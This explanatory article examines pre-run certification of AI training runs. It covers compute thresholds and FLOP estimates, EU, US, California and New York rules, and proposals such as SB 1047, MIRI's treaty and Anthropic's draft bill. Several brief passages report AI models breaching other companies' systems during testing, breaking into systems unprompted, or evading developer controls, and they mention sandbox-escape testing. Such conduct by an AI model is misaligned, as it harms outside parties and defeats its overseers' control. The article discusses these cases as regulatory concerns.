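# Certifying before it starts that an AI training or evaluation run will stay within binding limits

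## What does it mean to certify an AI run before it starts?

A run certificate is a statement, signed before an AI developer starts a large training or testing job, that the planned job complies with named limits. These limits are set outside the company, which cannot waive them. For example, a law might cap the computing power used for one model, or a treaty might forbid developers to let a model under test access anyone else's computers.

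"Certifying" an AI run has no settled legal meaning as of December 2026. Some laws in force require developers to notify a regulator or publish their safety policies, and a few companies assess their own runs in advance, but most writing about certifying a run still consists of proposals.

### Training runs, evaluation runs and FLOP

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training means repeatedly feeding the model data and adjusting those numbers to improve its output. A training run is one continuous, planned use of computers to do this. A language model's first big run is pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection and picks up general knowledge. Later runs shape the model further. In one kind, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts,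 and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Some of those tasks now involve running code or operating other software, so a model can act on computer systems during training.

During a run, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If hardware fails, they restart from the latest one. They can also load a checkpoint and use it, so even a half-finished run leaves a usable model behind.

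An evaluation run is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer gives the model tasks, often with tools and access to simulated or real computer systems, and records what happens. The run does not change the model's weights.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in one common number format, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

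Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 4×10^11 parameters on 3×10^13 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and expects the run to take 7.2×10^25 FLOP. That is roughly what 380,000 A100 chips would do in a week at full rated speed, which real chips never sustain. Suppose also that the law forbids anyone to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train one model. The run would use 72 per cent of that limit, so the developer appears able to certify it.

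Whether the developer can certify the run in advance depends on what compute the law counts. Neither Heim and Koessler nor the law journal article found an agreed standard for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent. The drafters of the EU's AI Act suggested in a recital that the count should include later stages too. The 1 per cent figure is now out of date, because developers put far more computing into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. Suppose the developer in the example follows pre-training with reinforcement learning that uses 40 per cent as much compute as pre-training did. The total comes to just over 10^26, so the model would break the cap if later stages counted, even though it complied on pre-training alone.

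### The parts of a certificate

A certificate therefore has to name its limits exactly, counting rule included. It needs five other things as well.

Somebody has to sign, preferably a named officer with the authority to change or stop the run. The signature applies to a written run plan that describes the model, the data, the compute, the hardware, the environment in which the model will operate and the rules for stopping. The plan comes with evidence that it fits the limits. For the compute cap, this would be the calculation behind the 7.2×10^25 figure and a record of how many chips the developer has reserved and for how long. For a ban on touching outside systems, it would be a description of the network and the results of attempts to get out of it.

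The certificate also needs to expire, perhaps on a set date or after a material change, meaning a change to the plan large enough that the certificate no longer covers the run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar expiry condition in its sample of a related document, the safety case. In that sample, the developer must prepare a new safety case if, among other things, further training uses more than a tenth of the original pre-training compute.

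Finally, a false statement has to carry a penalty, such as a fine or personal liability for the signer. Without one, a reviewer has little to go on beyond the developer's word. A sensible rule would distinguish breaking the cap from signing a false certificate. If the developer signs honestly at 7.2×10^25 and engineers later extend the run to 1.1×10^26, the company has broken the cap, but the certificate was true when signed. If the signer already knew of the planned extension, the certificate was false from the start, even if the company later drops the extension and never reaches the cap.

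A developer can describe a run's planned compute, number of chips and network layout in advance, but can much less easily promise what abilities the finished model will have. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI. To certify compliance with such a ban, a developer would have to predict what the training run will produce, even though perhaps nobody knows this in advance.

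### Notifications, licences, safety cases and release tests

Several existing or proposed instruments look like run certificates, and it is easy to take one for another.

A notification tells an authority that a run is planned or under way. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report planned or ongoing work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU also requires notification. A company can meet such a requirement while planning a run of any size, because the threshold only determines who has to report. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute thresholds. They regard training compute as a crude proxy for risk, useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look but generally a poor basis, on its own, for deciding what safety measures a developer must take.

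Their argument is a reason to oppose a hard cap, and so to avoid reading too much into a certificate of compliance with one. A run of 7.2×10^25 FLOP can still produce a dangerous model. The cap is attractive because the developer can estimate compute before training and an outsider can check it. These features make a limit easy to certify, but they have little to do with how well it tracks danger.

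A licence is permission from an authority, whereas a certificate is the developer's own statement and needs no approval unless the law requires it. A regulator can also read the certificate before deciding whether to grant a licence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out principles for legislation that lean towards licensing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to La Nación's summary, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* (2026), regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards did not match the models' capabilities. Under this proposal, the regulator would hold the power to block, however carefully the developer had prepared its paperwork.

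A certificate most closely resembles a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Both have a stated scope and a body of evidence. A developer typically prepares a safety case ahead of a major decision, and the paper allows that it could inform the decision to begin a training run. In the sample safety case, the developer undertakes to show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. In the example certificate, the developer undertakes to show that 7.2×10^25 is less than 10^26 and that the plan behind the first figure is complete. The safety case addresses the more important question but is far harder to get right. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general work, and that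 nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable AI systems. A regulator might reasonably want both documents, and should not accept a certificate in place of a safety case.

Testing a finished model before release can reveal abilities that no one predicted when the certificate was written months earlier. But it happens too late to prevent problems during training.

### Binding limits and company policy

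Many AI developers publish their own limits. A statement of compliance with those limits is different from a run certificate, though the two can look the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, illustrates the difference.

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund quote this promise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and report that Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay development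 if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has yet to match them.

Anthropic (2026) openly explained that it made the change because its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, partly because the old policy already contained an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They may be right that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not keep.

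For certification, however, it doesn't matter how good Anthropic's reasons were. A statement that a planned run complied with the policy would have referred to a different promise in March 2026 than in January, because the company had changed the policy in between. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting an oversight trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February. Many of the edits were minor, but the May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A developer that finds a planned run in conflict with its own policy can always amend the policy. Legislatures also amend caps, sometimes after companies lobby them, but then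 someone other than the signer of the certification makes the decision.

Voluntary limits still have some value. A company can set itself a stricter standard than any law, and can do so faster. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model from November to January to make staffing and technical changes, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No law required the delay, so the company could legally have started on schedule.

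### Why the start matters

Certifying a run before it starts is worth the trouble only if something can go wrong, or become hard to undo, before release, and both can happen. Scripps News mentions models that breached other companies during testing in 2026. A thief can copy a checkpoint of an unreleased model. Developers also use new models internally, including for research on the next ones. Anthropic evidently considers these stages risky, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and has sections on review before internal use and on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) during training and evaluations.

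Reviewing the plan before the run also matters because training a leading model costs at least millions of dollars. The developer can fix the flaw in the example plan by editing a document if a reviewer finds it before the run. If the reviewer finds it 60 per cent of the way through, the developer has already used about 4.3×10^25 FLOP and has many chips standing by. Stopping need not waste all the work, because the checkpoints preserve it, but everyone involved now has a strong reason to conclude that the flaw was not serious.

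The process around a certificate has five steps:

1. **Plan.** The developer writes the run plan, including the 7.2×10^25 FLOP estimate, what that figure counts and the point at which the run must stop.
2. **Certify.** A named officer compares the plan with the 10^26 cap and any other binding limits, attaches the evidence and signs.
3. **Review.** Someone who did not write the plan looks for errors and omissions, such as a later reinforcement-learning stage that the plan leaves out. Depending on the rules, this person may only advise or may have the power to hold up the run.
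4. **Run.** The developer starts the computers, keeps records and watches for departures from the plan. A material change sends it back to the first step.
5. **Verify.** An outside party, the verifier, checks whether the run that took place matches the one in the certificate. The verifier will need records that only exist if the developer set out to keep them, so the arrangements for this last step belong in the plan.

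## What must developers already tell regulators before a training run?

Of the rules for the largest AI developers, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a planned training run. A company must tell the European Commission about a very large model once it knows how much compute the training will take, which it usually knows before the run begins. The US government proposed a similar duty in 2024 but never put it into force. California and New York have passed laws that deal mostly with safety policies, releases and accidents. None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before training.

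### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. These companies must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. It is classed as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

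Training compute serves as a proxy for these capabilities. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must adjust this threshold when technical progress makes it outdated, but it had not done so by late July 2026. The version of the Act that includes that month's amendments still uses 10^25. The example run uses 7.2×10^25 FLOP, about seven times the threshold.

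The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) to notify the Commission "without delay". The notice is due no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition brings the duty forward into the planning stage. According to a recital in the Act, companies allocate computing resources before they train, so they can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

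Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. If the estimate falls short, they should keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, in case later training raises the total to the threshold.

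Even so, the notice can arrive after the run has begun. If the developer in the example settles its plan on 1 March and starts training on 8 March, the two-week deadline falls on 15 March, a week into the run. The requirement to notify "without delay" should lead to an earlier notice, but Article 52 does not require the developer to hold the run until it has notified the Commission, let alone until the Commission has replied.

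The notice can also be very short, with much less information than a run certificate would need. The Commission wants the compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. For the example run, that could be the figure 7.2×10^25 and a page explaining the formula.

A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The provider bears the burden of proof and may use forecasts of benchmark scores if the model is unfinished. It cannot cite its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still has the risk they are meant to control. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again on learning that the facts have changed substantially or that the Commission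 relied on substantially incomplete or misleading information.

The Act may not require notice for models that a company never intends to sell. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. The Commission's advice on early notification likewise concerns developers who train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A company that trained a 7.2×10^25 FLOP model only to help its own researchers might therefore argue that it owed no notice. The argument could fail, but exempting such a model would be strange because unreleased models already carry risks.

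### Estimating the compute

The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They contain the most detailed official method for working out a run's compute in advance, and they offer two approaches.

The architecture-based approach starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is

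C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. With 4×10^11 parameters and 3×10^13 tokens, the result is 7.2×10^25 FLOP, which is where the figure for the example run comes from.

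The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average fraction of that peak they achieve. In its worked examples, the Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes developers achieve half of it. On those assumptions, 20,000 H100s would take about 84 days to complete the example run.

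Before a run, the first formula is usually more reliable because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, while U in the second formula is a forecast. If the engineers keep the same 20,000 chips at an unusually high 60 per cent of peak for the full 84 days, the chips will perform about 8.6×10^25 operations. An outsider would still want both calculations. If the results differ widely, the developer has either made a mistake or reserved chips for something missing from the plan.

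Neither formula specifies which work to count. In the example, the reinforcement-learning stage takes the total to 1.008×10^26 FLOP. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must include any compute that directly updates the parameters, so the reinforcement-learning updates count.

The rule also covers some work outside the main run. If a developer uses a model to write 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of several others, it must count the compute used to train each one. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to a less precise number format.

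Providers need not count the compute used for evaluations, for exploratory research that only informs staff, or for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. When they use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, they also need not count the compute that trained the parent model.

The distillation rule could cause problems if a legislature copied it into a hard cap. If a developer trained a parent model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then distilled it into a second model with another 5×10^25, including the compute the parent used to generate the training data, each model would comply with a cap of 10^26. Yet the second model's abilities would depend on a total of 1.4×10^26 FLOP. This hardly matters for a notification threshold of 10^25, because the developer would have to report both models.

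The Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30 per cent of the reported one. It allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate before training is complete, and it expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. With an estimate of 7.2×10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5.0×10^25 to 9.4×10^25. That whole range is far above the EU's threshold, so the provider clearly has to notify the Commission.

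Under the hypothetical cap of 10^26, an estimate with a 30 per cent margin guarantees compliance only if it is below about 7.7×10^25. The pre-training run in the example falls just below that figure. With reinforcement learning included, the true total could be between 7.1×10^25 and 1.3×10^26, so the developer could not honestly certify that the model would stay under the cap. The regulator would not see the problem in the notice, because the estimate of 1.008×10^26 rounds to 1.0×10^26 at two significant figures, which is exactly the permitted amount. A regulator that wanted certificates could use the Commission's formulas, but it would have to demand a tighter margin or make developers plan well below the limit.

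### Powers and fines since August 2026

Providers have had to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models since 2 August 2025. Companies already training such a model on that date, or planning to, had two weeks to notify the Commission if they meant to sell it in the EU. For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who failed to notify it.

Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

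The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify, and can place the unreported model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. If the Commission doubts a compute estimate, it can request the chip records behind it, and a provider that doctors them risks a second fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

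A false notice is therefore potentially expensive for the company. Article 101 does not make the person who prepared it personally liable, though.

It is less clear how far the Commission could intervene in a run in progress. An order to reduce risks might conceivably affect how a provider continues training. But the Act does not let the Commission approve or refuse a run before it starts. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, instead encourages "close informal cooperation" during training. Providers can decline, though those that want a good relationship with the regulator have reason to accept.

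### The American reporting rule that never took effect

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The companies would have to describe their ongoing and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They would also have to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

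Commerce began on 26 January 2024 by sending a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports on what a company had done in the past three months and what it planned to do in the next six (Federal Register, 2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the proposal covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

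Under these rules, a developer that planned far ahead would have given plenty of warning, because its report for January to March would have listed any large run planned through the end of September. A developer that moved fast could have given none. If it decided in April to start a run in June, the run would have first appeared in the report for April to June, after training had begun. The EU's rule handles this case better because its two-week notification period starts when the provider learns that its model will cross the threshold.

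Judged by its pre-training compute alone, the example run would have escaped the American rule, but the computers it ran on might still have been covered. Akin Gump reports that the proposal also applied to clusters of fast-networked chips capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full rated speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report the locations and computing power of such clusters, which the government could have compared with the developers' own accounts.

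Commerce justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. The Bureau argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know how many companies were building them, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. The Bureau did not propose to approve or block any run. A company that stopped doing reportable work would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

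President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposed rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, had listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. American developers therefore have no duty under the rule to report planned runs.

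The legal power behind the proposal probably still exists. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about the industries that support national defence. An older order, Executive Order 13603, had already given Commerce that power, and the Biden order only told it to use the power on AI. A later president could presumably give the same instruction without waiting for Congress.

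### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

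Section 3, on the most advanced models, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. The departments also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers to ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

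A developer could approach the government while a model was still in training, before any release test. But the government needs a working model to measure, so it cannot determine before a run whether the scheme will cover the resulting model. Participation is also voluntary.

Trump addressed licensing in Section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause mentions developing models as well as releasing them, so it covers permission to train. It only stops officials from using this section as the legal basis for a licence, and it leaves Congress free to create one.

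In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, including under 18 U.S.C. 1030, the main federal law against hacking. That law is already a binding external limit on runs in which a model can act on other computers, since no developer can waive it. But it doesn't require developers to state anything before a run. Prosecutors might also struggle to apply it to a developer whose model broke into a system unprompted, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended.

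### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the example, the law would apply to the developer only because the planned reinforcement-learning stage would take the total above that threshold.

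It would come in early, too. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, so the company would fall under the law from the first day of pre-training. But it would not have to tell California about the run. Its duties concern other moments:

- **Release.** The developer must publish a report on a new model before releasing it or at the same time.
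- **Internal use.** A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- **Accidents.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

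Developers above the revenue line must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. This gives some legal force to the company policies that the first section distinguished from binding limits. If a developer promised in its framework to get an outside review before any run above 5×10^25 FLOP, starting such a run without the review would break California law. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about compliance with the framework.

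The developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that had promised an outside review could delete the promise, start the run, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. SB 53 therefore makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but the company can still waive that policy. The $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of a run of this size.

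New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended act likewise applies to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on their models at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state, but the registration covers only the company and doesn't describe its planned runs.

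### No approval before training

None of these laws and orders requires government approval before a training run. No other country is known to require it for general-purpose models, although only a full survey of national laws could confirm this. China comes closest among the major AI powers, but its security assessments and filings for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they come after training. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have imposed safety duties before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

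The table sets out the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Notice or approval | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Model has passed 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows it will | Without delay, and within two weeks | Notice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Commerce proposal under Executive Order 14110 (never in force; order revoked in 2025) | Model above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Notice | None in force |
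| Executive Order 14409 (in force; scheme voluntary) | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Neither; developers may offer access | None for staying out |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Model above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | At release; about every three months for internal use; 15 days or 24 hours after an incident | Publication and notice, but none for a planned run | Up to $1 million per violation |
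| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developer with a model above 10^26 operations | At release; 72 hours after an incident | Publication and notice, but none for a planned run | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

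## Who wants training runs to need approval, and on what terms?

Researchers, California legislators and, since late 2026, the head of one leading AI company have proposed rules that could stop a training run before it starts. Some proposals would require developers to get approval from inspectors or a government agency, while others would let developers judge their own plans but punish them for judging badly. None is law as of December 2026.

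### Two international proposals from 2023

A 2023 proposal on an online forum set two thresholds for the size of a run's "compute graph", meaning all the calculations that lead to the finished model. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, developers could train only under the supervision of state or international inspectors. Above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, they could train only if a supermajority of an international expert board found their safety measures convincing and every participating government agreed.

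The inspectors would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute. They could pause the run at any time if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. The important decisions about a run between the two thresholds would therefore come after it started.

The counting rule is stricter than the EU's. Developers would have to include the compute behind any model they built on and any model that generated their training data, going back to September 2021. A model distilled with 5×10^25 FLOP from a parent that took 9×10^25 would count as 1.4×10^26. This closes the EU's distillation loophole, but taken literally, the rule makes an exact count almost impossible, because text collected from the web since 2021 includes a lot of output from AI models whose training compute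 is secret.

The thresholds would also rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. But the expert board could quickly lower them if someone discovered a more efficient training method, so a run certified in March might be over the limit by May unless the rules protected runs already under way.

The proposal left licensing, registering training plans and verifying compute for later work. A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

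### California's SB 1047

California came closest to enacting a requirement like a run certificate. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon causing mass casualties or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

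A developer that could exclude this had to certify its conclusion, with reasons, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that certified falsely risked prosecution for perjury. The developer did not need the office's permission to begin.

The certificate concerned what the finished model could do, which is much harder to know in advance than the size of a run. The bill offered one shortcut, which let a developer certify a model that would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe. That would help a company training a model behind the state of the art, but not one training the most capable model.

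Developers that could not certify could still train if they protected the model against theft, built a way to shut it down promptly and wrote a detailed safety protocol. They had to hold off only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The effective limit on the most worrying runs was therefore this vaguer test, and developers judged for themselves whether they met it.

The bill was fairly lenient towards honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a developer that certified in good faith but was wrong would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and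 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also order a developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Opponents of the bill attacked its perjury clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points they misrepresented. Perjury generally requires knowingly swearing to something untrue, so an engineer whose honest forecast proved wrong would not have committed it.

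The legislature gradually moved the judgement about safety to after training. By June, a California State Assembly analysis described a bill under which developers would set up good governance before training and assess the model's risks afterwards. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division in August in response to industry advice. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

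The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still required developers to have cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol ready before training. They also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the attorney general. They no longer had to determine beforehand that the model would be safe, but they had to take reasonable care. They could not release the model, or use it beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

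The final bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. With reinforcement learning included, the example run takes 1.008×10^26 FLOP, or about 56 million H100-hours at half of peak speed. This would cost about $113 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would cover the model. If the price were $1.50 an hour, the run would cost about $85 million and the bill would not cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

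The final fines were also proportional to cost. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the example run at $113 million, the maximum first fine would be about $11 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss small models in risky uses and over-regulate large ones in harmless uses. He had a point about the small models, but size only determined which developers owed the duties, and a developer whose large model was harmless could have met the duty of care fairly easily. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom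 signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as protecting the public while supporting innovation.

### A worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, proposed far tighter limits in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

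With reinforcement learning included, the example run is about 100 times the upper limit, so no certificate could make it legal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4×10^24 FLOP and would also have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms and data yield more capability from the same compute every year.

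For the same reason, a compute cap alone would not stop progress, so the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. This ban is probably the treaty's weakest part, because a developer can show how many chips a run will use but would find it much harder to prove that none of its researchers is working on a forbidden idea. Scher and colleagues suggest relying on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

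To enforce the compute limits, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through mandatory reporting, power consumption and intelligence work. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. A small group could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would take years.

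An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Countries that defied it could face economic sanctions and visa bans, and ultimately action to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues say that governments lack the political will for this plan today. They also admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the chance is much smaller, or that developers can control the risk by less drastic means, has little reason to accept the plan.

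### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill grew out of a framework the company had published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models posing a significant risk of catastrophe, but it didn't ask for a similar power over training.

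The draft keeps to that approach. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model.

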